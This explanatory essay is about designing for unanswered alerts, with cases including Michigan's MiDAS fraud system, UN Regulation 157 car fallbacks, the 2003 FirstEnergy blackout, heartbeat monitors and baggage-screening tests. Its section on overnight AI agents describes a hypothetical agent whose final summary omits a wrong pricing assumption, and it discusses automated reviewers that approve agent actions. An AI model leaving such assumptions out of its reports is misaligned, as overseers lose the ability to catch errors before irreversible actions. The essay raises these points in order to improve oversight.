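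MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who received paper letters had 14. If no answer came, the agency's rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. The software usually applied these rules at night, although staff sometimes applied them instead. Unlike the form it replaced, the questionnaire did not warn people that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

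Further silence had further consequences.

| What the claimant did not do | What followed |
|---|---|
| Answer the questionnaire within 10 or 14 days | A finding of deliberate fraud, with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment |
| Appeal within 30 days | A demand for the overpayment, the penalty and interest |
| Pay | Seizure of tax refunds, and then of wages if the refunds were not enough |

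The agency escalated the penalties but generally kept sending messages to the same account or postal address. For some people, losing a tax refund was the first sign they could not miss.

Answering did not necessarily help, because some multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also wrote that any mistake was unintentional. According to a lawyer quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, a state audit in April 2016 found that one such question was whether people had applied for benefits because they needed the money.

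#### Messages to unused accounts and old addresses

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five people who brought the federal case, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Ten months later the agency posted a questionnaire to her online benefits account and emailed her to check the account. She admitted sometimes deleting the agency's emails and not reading the letters in her account, because she was no longer seeking benefits. Because she had not responded, the agency found in May 2015 that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

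Kristen Mendyk had chosen to receive letters on paper but had moved. Between December 2014 and October 2016, several of the agency's letters came back as undeliverable. For much of that time, the state was taking her tax refunds and part of her wages, $5,983.71 in total. Michelle Davison gave the agency a new address after one of its notices came back, but the agency never sent her the questionnaire again. She eventually appealed and won.

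The agency's rules treated people it had not reached the same way as people who had chosen not to answer, even though it could have identified some of those it had not reached from returned letters.

The claimants had some responsibility too, because they had agreed to check their accounts or keep their addresses current. Mendyk and another claimant later signed court settlements admitting fraud, although Mendyk maintained that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors could not be held liable. In its decision, published by FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court noted that the remaining four claimants had some notice and at least 30 days to appeal before the state took any money. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

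Those facts matter for deciding who was legally at fault, but they don't make the design any better, because an agency should expect people who no longer receive benefits to stop checking a benefits account.

#### How often the findings were wrong

The agency first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by the computer, according to a Guardian report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. Associated Press (2017) puts the error rate at 93%. A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). MIRS News Service breaks down the results.

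| Who handled the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

(The first number of cases is calculated by subtraction.) A reversal means the agency withdrew the fraud finding, though the person might still have been overpaid by mistake. Investigators' cases had a lower error rate, but they may have been easier to judge. Even so, the agency reversed almost half of them, so putting a person in the process was not enough to prevent frequent errors.

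WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the people in this review had not appealed. Their failure to appeal was therefore very poor evidence that they accepted the finding.

An agency can learn little from silence when most people don't see its messages, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 have cheated. Half of the cheats would ignore a questionnaire that they saw, compared with a tenth of the honest people. If everyone sees it, 50 cheats and 90 honest people stay silent, so most of the silent people are honest and 36% have cheated. If nine in ten people never see it, 95 cheats and 819 honest people stay silent, and the share who have cheated falls to 10.4%, almost the same as the 10% among everyone flagged.

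People who did appeal could face a long wait. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge in April 2015. A second audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

#### Refunds and the settlement

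The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. To settle an earlier federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

The agency refunded $20.8 million after the 2017 review. In October 2022 the state announced the settlement of another lawsuit (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million, and about 3,200 people had joined the case when a judge gave final approval, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. That is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused in total, according to University of Michigan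 (2024), so most were not part of this settlement.

Before MiDAS launched, a consulting firm had proposed a different design in which the software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. An examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. This would have been better than an automatic finding, but it would have made agreeing with the computer easier than disagreeing. A safer default would have been to leave the case open until somebody reached the claimant, perhaps by telephone. The agency could also have asked for the overpayment back without alleging fraud.

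### A car that plans for an absent driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers cars that can keep their own lane and speed for long periods. They may do so at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver can do something else but must be available to take over, and the regulation specifies what the car must do if the driver does not respond.

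| Time after the request to take over | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both, and suspend other activities on its built-in screens |
| Within 4 seconds | Strengthen the warning and include a physical one, such as vibration, unless the car is standing still |
| From 10 seconds | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop |
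| After stopping | Stay there until someone moves it manually, with the hazard lights on unless someone turns them off |

The car may begin this manoeuvre after ten seconds at the earliest, or at once after a severe failure. The rule sets no latest time. Later supplements to the regulation concern other matters, such as data records and lane changes, judging by the summaries on the page for GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022).

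The car has to keep driving safely throughout. At 130 km/h it covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. It then needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop if it slows by 4 metres per second every second, the most that the regulation normally allows. The total is 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. For a foreseeable event, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must alert the driver early enough that it can still stop before getting there.

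Silence tells us more in the car than it did in MiDAS, even though the driver has ten seconds to respond rather than ten days, because the car has already checked that the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and available to drive. To confirm availability, it checks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 more seconds at most it issues a request to take over. A driver who responds by taking hold of the wheel must also be attentive, for example by looking at the road. This guards against empty acknowledgements like those of doctors who click through hospital alerts.

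Failing to answer is also easier to recover from in the car. An attentive driver who took too long can drive away after the car stops, whereas a Michigan claimant had to get a fraud finding overturned. The car records the request, the reason for it and the start of the manoeuvre, each timed to within a second, so an investigator can later tell which request the driver did not answer.

Stopping on a motorway is still dangerous. A car that can change lanes by itself may be able to reach the hard shoulder, but others stop in their lane, where a vehicle behind may hit them. The regulation calls for the least risky stop available. It specifies a design but does not show how many crashes that design prevents.

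Newer UN rules cover automated driving more widely. UN News (2026) reports that they require manufacturers to monitor how their vehicles perform on the road. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, states that a vehicle that depends on a person to take over must bring itself to a safe state if that person does not respond. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the newer rules from Regulation 157.

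### AI agents that work overnight

An engineer at the driverless technology company Nuro ran a coding agent from 10 pm to 5 am. It produced three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally take effect only after someone accepts them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, gives this as an example of what Anthropic's automatic reviewer makes possible. Other users run scheduled jobs, such as compiling notes from the day's messages.

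In such a run, the automatic reviewer answers most requests for permission, but Anthropic's original design went back to asking the user after the reviewer repeatedly blocked actions. At 2 am there may be nobody to ask, so whoever sets up the run needs to know whether it would wait, end or carry on without the blocked step.

Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a system that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through a messaging app. This works while somebody is reading the messages, but overnight each request becomes a pull notification that waits until morning. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, dealt with one kind of sensitive action in advance by setting auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

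A question about what the user wants is different from a request for permission. If a spreadsheet doesn't state whether its prices include tax, a reviewer that looks for dangerous commands has no reason to block either assumption. Agents at Garner Health pause for a person when they need information they can't find. Pausing at 10:20 pm may leave an agent idle all night, but guessing may lead it to spend those hours building on a mistake.

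Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This saves people time, but it also lets an agent make more choices before anyone looks. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that by the time somebody notices a problem, the choices that caused it may be long past and nobody may have been watching. Foster does not measure how often this happens.

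#### The assumption at step 3

Suppose a company asks an agent to calculate a 5% price rise for its 8,000 subscribers, forecast how many will leave, and prepare a notice to them. The agent finds a monthly price of €12.00 in the sales file, which doesn't specify whether the price includes the 20% sales tax. The agent assumes it does and calculates a new price of €12.60.

By step 60, the new price is in a finished table with no sign that it was in doubt. The agent checks that every price has risen by 5%, and they all have. In its final summary, the agent accurately reports that it updated the prices, passed the checks and drafted the notice, but it doesn't mention the assumption.

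The summary covers results, so it omits step 3, which produced none that anyone asked for. The later check could not expose the mistake because it used the same assumption. In a long run, the agent may also no longer have access to step 3 when it writes the summary. According to Foster, accountability for decisions whose context has left an agent's working memory is an unsolved research problem.

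If €12.00 did not include tax, customers were really paying €14.40, and the new price should have been €15.12. Customers would be told of a price rise when their price was actually falling by 12.5%. The company would lose €2.10 per customer before tax, or €16,800 a month, compared with the intended price.

#### Three decisions in one night

The same run leads to two more decisions. At 1 am the agent finds that the forecast will not be ready until 2 pm. Renting extra computers for €600 would finish the work in three hours. At 4 am the notice is ready to send. Under the company's contracts, customers must receive the notice by noon on Friday, two days later, or the price rise has to wait a month.

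| Decision | Default if nobody answers | Deadline | Place in the morning report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible: does €12.00 include tax? | Assume that it does, mark every figure that depends on this, and continue | Before anyone sends the notice | Second, with the effect of being wrong |
| Costly: spend €600 to finish the forecast sooner? | Don't spend it; start the slower calculation at once | 5 am, the last time at which the faster one could finish by 8 am | Third, with the new finishing time |
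| Irreversible: send the notice? | Save it as a draft | A person must decide by noon on Friday; escalate to a deputy on Thursday afternoon | First, marked as not sent |

For the tax question, suppose there is a 25% chance that the assumption is wrong. Repeating the calculation would cost perhaps €40, so proceeding has an expected cost of €10, which is worth paying to avoid losing a night's work. Sending the notice with the same 25% chance of a wrong price would have an expected cost of €4,200 in the first month alone. Waiting until morning to send it costs nothing as long as it goes out by Friday.

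The tax assumption is easy to reverse only until the notice goes out. The email program should therefore hold the notice until the tax question is settled, even if somebody approves the notice itself. Otherwise a manager could approve a well-written email at 8:05, and it would go out before they reached the tax question, the second item in the report, at 8:10.

Renting the computers for €600 is better if six hours are worth more than €100 each, and the owner could have authorised it before going to bed. Otherwise, the slower calculation is a sensible default, and starting it at 1 am avoids wasting time while waiting for an answer.

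The system should never treat silence as consent to an irreversible action, even when a deadline passes. As the deadline approaches, the system should try another person, and if nobody answers, the company should accept that the price rise will be late. Foster suggests enforcing important limits in a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent. In this example, the agent could be allowed to draft emails but have no access to the program that sends them.

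The company could also have avoided the first decision. If the agent had read all the files and listed its questions before the owner went to bed, someone could have answered the tax question in a few seconds.

### A full log and a short list

If the agent takes one action every 20 seconds, a seven-hour run produces 1,260 log entries. At five seconds each, reading them takes an hour and 45 minutes. The log is necessary for tracing a mistake, but few people will read it every morning. A list of decisions awaiting review might look like this instead:

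1. **Not sent:** the price notice to 8,000 customers. Please approve or reject it by noon on Friday. Item 2 must be settled first.
2. **Assumed:** the current price of €12.00 includes tax. If it doesn't, the new price should be €15.12 instead of €12.60. Recalculating takes 20 minutes.
3. **Not bought:** €600 of extra computing. The forecast will be ready at 2 pm.

Each item gives the default the agent used and what the reader can still change. Foster similarly recommends that summaries for supervisors include pending decisions as well as goals, the current state and recent actions.

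The agent should add each item to the list when it makes the decision, because a list written from memory at the end would have the same gaps as the final summary. Separate software can add some items, such as blocked actions, purchases and attempts to contact people, without relying on the agent. At Gusto, another company in Vorwerck's article, about 10% of session records included a block by the automatic reviewer, so a list of blocks would be empty after most sessions.

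Assumptions are harder to capture, because an agent may not recognise that it has made one. Someone should occasionally compare the list with a sample of the log, especially the early steps, where a mistake affects the most later work. Pull requests need the same care, because a reviewer who sees only the changed code and passing tests can miss an assumption as easily as someone who reads only the final summary.

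The list also has to stay short, or it will cause approval fatigue. The system can merge items that have the same cause and leave out choices that affect nothing outside the task. If 40 important items remain, the instructions were probably too vague for an unattended run.

A morning report is a pull notification unless something draws a particular person's attention to it. The report should also serve as a heartbeat for the run, so a separate program should alert the owner if no report has arrived by 8 am.

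## Testing the alert path and the people on it

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working, and the company had no way of alerting its control-room operators to the failure. Over the next hour and a half, three of its main power lines touched trees and shut down, and the operators got no alarm for any of them. The blackout that followed cut off 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*.

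NERC, which writes reliability rules for North America's power grid, found in its 2004 final report on the blackout that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software.

### Why a quiet screen looked like a quiet grid

Two processes in the alarm software changed the same piece of data at the same moment, which sent the software into an endless loop. It stopped producing alarms without shutting down or showing an error, while the rest of the system kept collecting accurate grid readings and passing them to neighbouring companies. The fault had not appeared in more than three million hours of use, and engineers needed about eight weeks to find it.

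After 14:14, the screen would have shown no new alarms whatever happened on the grid, so the lack of alarms was no longer evidence that little had happened. The operators could still have found a failed line by searching their displays, but they had no reason to search. They also had no map board, a wall display that shows the state of every major line at a glance.

Several outsiders telephoned with evidence that contradicted the screen.

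| Time | What happened | Response in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring power company, asks about a line that shut down and reconnected itself at 14:27 | The operators have no alarm for it and do not pursue it |
| 15:05 | The first of the three lines fails | None |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from equipment at its own end | An operator replies that without an alarm there is no sign of a problem |
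| 15:32 | The second line fails | None |
| 15:35–15:36 | Two power plants report electrical disturbances, and the regional coordinator warns of a possible overload | The operators suspect trouble on somebody else's system |
| 15:41 | The third line fails | None |
| 15:42 | A power plant calls again about voltage spikes | One operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |

The operators judged the calls by the screen, which showed no alarms, and did not consider that the calls might mean the screen was wrong. The lack of alarms may even have misled AEP, which decided a minute after its second call to treat its own recording of the fault as a fluke.

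The computer staff did receive automatic pages that afternoon, when the main server failed at 14:41 and when its backup failed at 14:54. They restarted the main server by 15:08, and its start-up checks showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarm software was still stuck. Nobody on the computer staff had told the operators about the failures or asked them whether alarms were arriving again.

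NERC concludes that a full test after the restart would have exposed the fault as early as 15:08. That was 58 minutes before the loss of a fourth line, after which the blackout was difficult or impossible to stop. It is less certain that the operators would have used those minutes well, because they had never trained for emergencies on a simulator. NERC also counts the overgrown trees as a cause, so a working alarm system was only one thing that could have prevented the blackout.

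### What the grid's standards now require

The rule that addresses this failure took effect in April 2018, almost 15 years after the failure. According to NERC, the rule grew out of its *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations, Final Report* (2008), and work on it paused in 2011 before resuming. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the rule in its *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016).

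NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires each regional coordinator to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its system operators when the alarm software fails. *TOP-010-1(i)* requires the same of the organisations that run the lines and balance supply with demand. Notifying the operators closes the gap of 2003, when the pages went only to computer staff.

The monitor can be part of the same computer system as the alarm software, as long as it keeps working when the alarm software stalls. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that an earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor, but the drafters removed the word for clarity. A monitor inside FirstEnergy's system could have caught the stall at 14:14, even if it had gone down with the servers 40 minutes later. But if a power cut or crash had stopped both the monitor and the alarm software at once,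 the operators would still have had no warning that the alarms had failed.

The rule's evidence requirement is weaker. A company can prove compliance with operator logs or printouts, but also with a system specification, which shows only that somebody designed a monitor. NERC also rates the duty "medium" risk, which by its definition means that a violation is unlikely to lead to cascading failures. This rating is hard to reconcile with the 2003 blackout.

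### How a heartbeat works

Silence is informative only if the system sends a signal whenever all is well. FirstEnergy's ordinary alarms could have been a rough signal of this kind, since NERC would have expected scores of them in those 90 minutes. Suppose the usual number was 40, arriving independently. A 15-minute silence would then occur by chance in about one quarter-hour out of 800. A program that flagged every such silence would have caught the fault by about 14:30, but it would also have raised a false alarm about every eight days, and more often on quiet nights.

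A heartbeat removes the guesswork because it comes at fixed intervals. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes how to build one with Prometheus, a widely used program for monitoring computer systems:

1. Write an alert rule whose condition is always true, so that the alert never stops.
2. Have the program that distributes alerts send this one to an outside service every few minutes.
3. Set the outside service to restart a timer whenever the alert arrives, and to notify a person if the timer runs out.

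People receive no alerts while everything works. Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends a single test of the whole alert path, through to email, rather than separate alerts about each component, because it produces less noise. The test can also catch a broken connection between two components that each seem healthy.

The timer has to allow for an occasional lost heartbeat. A system that sends one every five minutes sends 288 a day. If one in 1,000 is lost for some harmless reason, a service that raises an alarm after a single missing heartbeat will raise about two false alarms a week. If it waits for two in a row, and the losses are unrelated, it will raise about one every nine and a half years. A 12-minute timer waits for two missing heartbeats and still reveals a real failure within 7 to 12 minutes. At FirstEnergy, it would have alerted someone by 14:26, which was 39 minutes before the first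 of the three lines failed.

For scheduled jobs, the signal is a successful run. The Prometheus documentation suggests allowing time for at least two full runs, so a job that starts every four hours and takes an hour gets a limit of ten hours. For a daily backup like GitLab's, whose failure emails bounced for months, the limit would be about two days.

#### Keeping the watcher separate

Monitoring is useless if it fails together with the system it monitors. When much of Google Cloud failed on 12 June 2025, Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status page had failed too. Some customers also lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. These details come from Google's report, which the software company Ventrata copied to its status page. Google has since promised to keep its monitoring and communications running when its cloud is down, according to CRN's *Google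 Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*.

Running the watcher on a different server may not be enough if both servers depend on the same network, power supply or cloud account. The watcher also needs its own way to reach a person. If it sends its warning through the mail server that has just failed, nobody will receive it.

Some organisations generate a heartbeat alert but have no service that detects when it stops. The documentation for Big Bang, a US Defense Department software platform, suggests sending the always-firing alert to a "null" receiver, which discards it. *Always Firing Alerts*, from the database company Yellowbrick, describes the same arrangement as a way to prevent noise. Someone who opens the right screen can still check that the alert is there, but nobody is notified if it stops. An outside service that reacts only to a missing heartbeat would also avoid the noise.

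The watcher that checks for the daily test alert also needs testing. In a guide to daily test alerts, the software developer Stapelberg (2015) sets up the watcher before the test alert exists, so the watcher's first email is about the missing alert. This shows that the watcher can raise an alert and that its email arrives. Switching the test alert off on purpose every few months would show that the watcher still works.

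#### What a heartbeat can't show

Heartbeats are good at revealing technical faults. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists the usual ones as wrong settings, bad passwords, wrong addresses and firewalls. But a heartbeat tests only the parts it passes through. If a separate process at FirstEnergy had sent heartbeats, they would have continued while the alarm software was stuck, much as the start-up checks showed every process running. To catch such a fault, a heartbeat has to pass all the way through the same queue as real alarms.

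A heartbeat alert uses only one alert rule. Another rule with a mistyped threshold may never produce an alert, and the heartbeat will continue regardless. The heartbeat also ends at a machine, so it doesn't test whether a real alert would reach someone who is on duty, awake and able to deal with it.

### Drills with harmless alerts

A drill tests how people respond to an alert, which a heartbeat does not test. A hospital laboratory, for example, could enter a potassium level of 6.9 for a fictional patient on a real ward and let the software flag it. An observer would record who answers, how soon, and what that person proposes to do, then stop the drill before anyone prepares a treatment.

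A drill can miss a fault if it starts partway along the alert path. At the Houston veterans' hospital, a test message sent straight to a doctor's inbox would have arrived without revealing the wrong setting. A fictional screening result entered in the usual way, with a laboratory colleague as the ordering clinician, would have gone to that colleague and exposed the error.

Organisers must also decide whether to label the alert as a test. A labelled test shows whether the message arrives and someone answers. Only an unlabelled test can show whether the recipient would recognise the danger, but it may draw staff away from a real emergency. Skipping drills at busy times reduces that risk, but the results then cover only quiet times, when people respond best. A reasonable compromise is to label most drills and run a few unlabelled ones, each with an observer who can call it off.

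Drills need repeating after every change to the alert path. Grafana Labs' *The inside scoop on alerting changes in Kubernetes Monitoring* describes a change to a monitoring product after which alerts still fire but no longer use the contacts that customers had set up. A drill the week before would not have caught this. A new rota or phone provider can break the path in the same way.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

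Airports have tested people with planted signals on a far larger scale. In *threat image projection*, software occasionally inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and is immediately told whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the test ends before anyone stops the passenger, and the officer examines the bag again without the inserted image.

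#### Whether the scores measure detection

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of data from a European airport to test whether the scores are meaningful. Its 728 officers saw about 1.2 million planted images, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the X-ray position.

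Officers found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing. For an officer with an average chance of passing, that is an increase from 79% to about 85%. The scores are therefore useful for comparing officers, but they overstate how many real threats officers would find, because detection rates were higher for planted images than in covert tests.

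A fair comparison also takes many images, since some officers happen to get easier ones. Buser and colleagues measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers. An average of 125 images per officer in each half-year gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the officer, and that took an average of 214 images.

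Scores often have consequences. EU rules require extra training for officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers. Suppose the threshold is 85% and an officer's true detection rate is 90%. The officer has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring below the threshold through bad luck if tested on 50 images, and about a 1% chance if tested on 200.

#### Whether planting threats improves detection

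The evidence that planted images improve detection is weaker. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but an officer who saw the average number throughout would have seen about 2,760. These came from two collections of roughly 1,000 images each, with every item shown from four angles, so the officer must have seen the same items several times.

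Planted images probably help, because laboratory studies have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Planted images make targets less rare and give officers feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. But the airport study had no comparison group that worked without planted images, so it can't show how large the benefit is.

Planting threats could also do harm, because an officer who has only ever seen fictional threats may conclude that a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no planted image. This is one reason the researchers do not think planted images can replace covert tests, which also check the searches that officers do by hand.

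### Recognising a test and paying for it

People may also pass a test because they recognise it as one. Some planted threats look artificial, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 officers examined 600 images with planted threats in a simulated task. The threat was badly aligned in about one image in six, and the misalignment made it easier to find.

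The effect on overall scores was small: the researchers estimate that without these flaws, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. The choice of bag mattered much more. Leaving out images of uncluttered bags lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. Organisers of other drills should probably worry more about whether the test is too easy than about whether staff can spot a fake.

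But alert drills may be easier to recognise than planted images. Staff soon notice if the test always comes at 10 am on a Tuesday, or if the fictional patient has no medical history. It helps to vary the time and details, and to include nights and holidays, when a real alert is most likely to go astray.

Tests also add to staff workload. On the children's unit in Philadelphia where one alarm in 235 needed action, one planted alarm for every 235 real ones would increase the number of alarms by less than half a per cent. It would also double the number worth answering, which might make nurses slightly quicker to respond. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, there would be about seven planted alarms for each real one that needed action, and nurses would learn that an alarm that seems to matter is usually a test. Each planted alarm would also send a nurse to a bedside, perhaps from another patient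 who needs help, whereas a planted image takes an airport officer a few seconds. A low rate is therefore better at the bedside, even though it takes longer to produce useful figures.

Approval requests are more like baggage images. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands among an AI agent's requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer answers. Reviewers might then learn to look for the imitations instead of thinking about what each command does.

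### One measure for each stage

A log of test alerts can supply a measure for every stage from recording to action.

| Stage | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Share of planted events that appear in the log | Planted events may be easier to detect than real ones |
| Addressing | Share of alerts sent to someone on duty who had the power to act | The rota used to check this may itself be out of date |
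| Delivery | Share that arrive on the recipient's device within a set time | A phone in a locker can send a receipt |
| Noticing | Share acknowledged before the deadline | People click without reading, or act without clicking |
| Understanding | Share of recipients who can say what is wrong and what it calls for | Being asked makes people think harder than they otherwise would |
| Action | Share followed by the right action in time | People may try harder if they suspect a test |

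Each share should be calculated from all the planted events, not just those that got through the previous stage. If 100 alerts go out, 90 arrive and 72 are acknowledged, the acknowledgement rate among delivered alerts is 80%. If the night-time messages then stop arriving, only 60 alerts may get through, of which 54 are acknowledged. The rate among delivered alerts rises to 90%, although 18 fewer alerts have been acknowledged.

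People can meet an acknowledgement target just by clicking, so it is safer to judge the arrangement by the last row and use the other rows to find where it fails.

### Sixty tests without a loss

Suppose a company plants 60 test alerts over three months and all of them arrive. It would be natural to conclude that delivery is perfect, but 60 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. If the path really lost 5% of alerts, the chance that all 60 would arrive is

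0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or a little under one in 20. The company therefore can't rule out a loss rate of about 5% at the usual 95% level of confidence. In general, after *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

The last row shows the standard that each of five stages must meet for 99 in 100 recorded messages to end in action. If one of the 60 alerts were lost, the loss rate could be as high as almost 8%, rather than 5%.

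The same 60 tests reveal more about the people. Suppose recipients acknowledged 54 alerts in time, understood 51 and took the right action for 45. The whole path then succeeded in 75% of tests, and its true success rate is probably between about 63% and 84%. That range is narrow enough to show that the company has a problem after delivery, but too wide to show whether a modest repair worked. To reliably detect an improvement from 75% to 85%, the company would need about 250 tests before the change and 250 after it.

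All of these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real alerts. If the company ran all 60 tests on weekday afternoons, it hasn't tested delivery at night. If a third of real alerts come at night and a fifth of those get lost, the company loses almost 7% of its alerts to a problem these tests can't detect.

Heartbeats can do most of the testing of the mechanical stages. One every five minutes makes 8,640 tests in 30 days. If none goes missing, the loss rate on the part of the path they cover could still be as high as about 0.03%, by the rule of three. Failures come in clusters, so the real assurance is weaker, but heartbeats don't take up anyone's attention. The company can then reserve its drills for testing how people respond. Sixty drills in three months, shared among 12 people on the rota, would give each person one about every 18 days.
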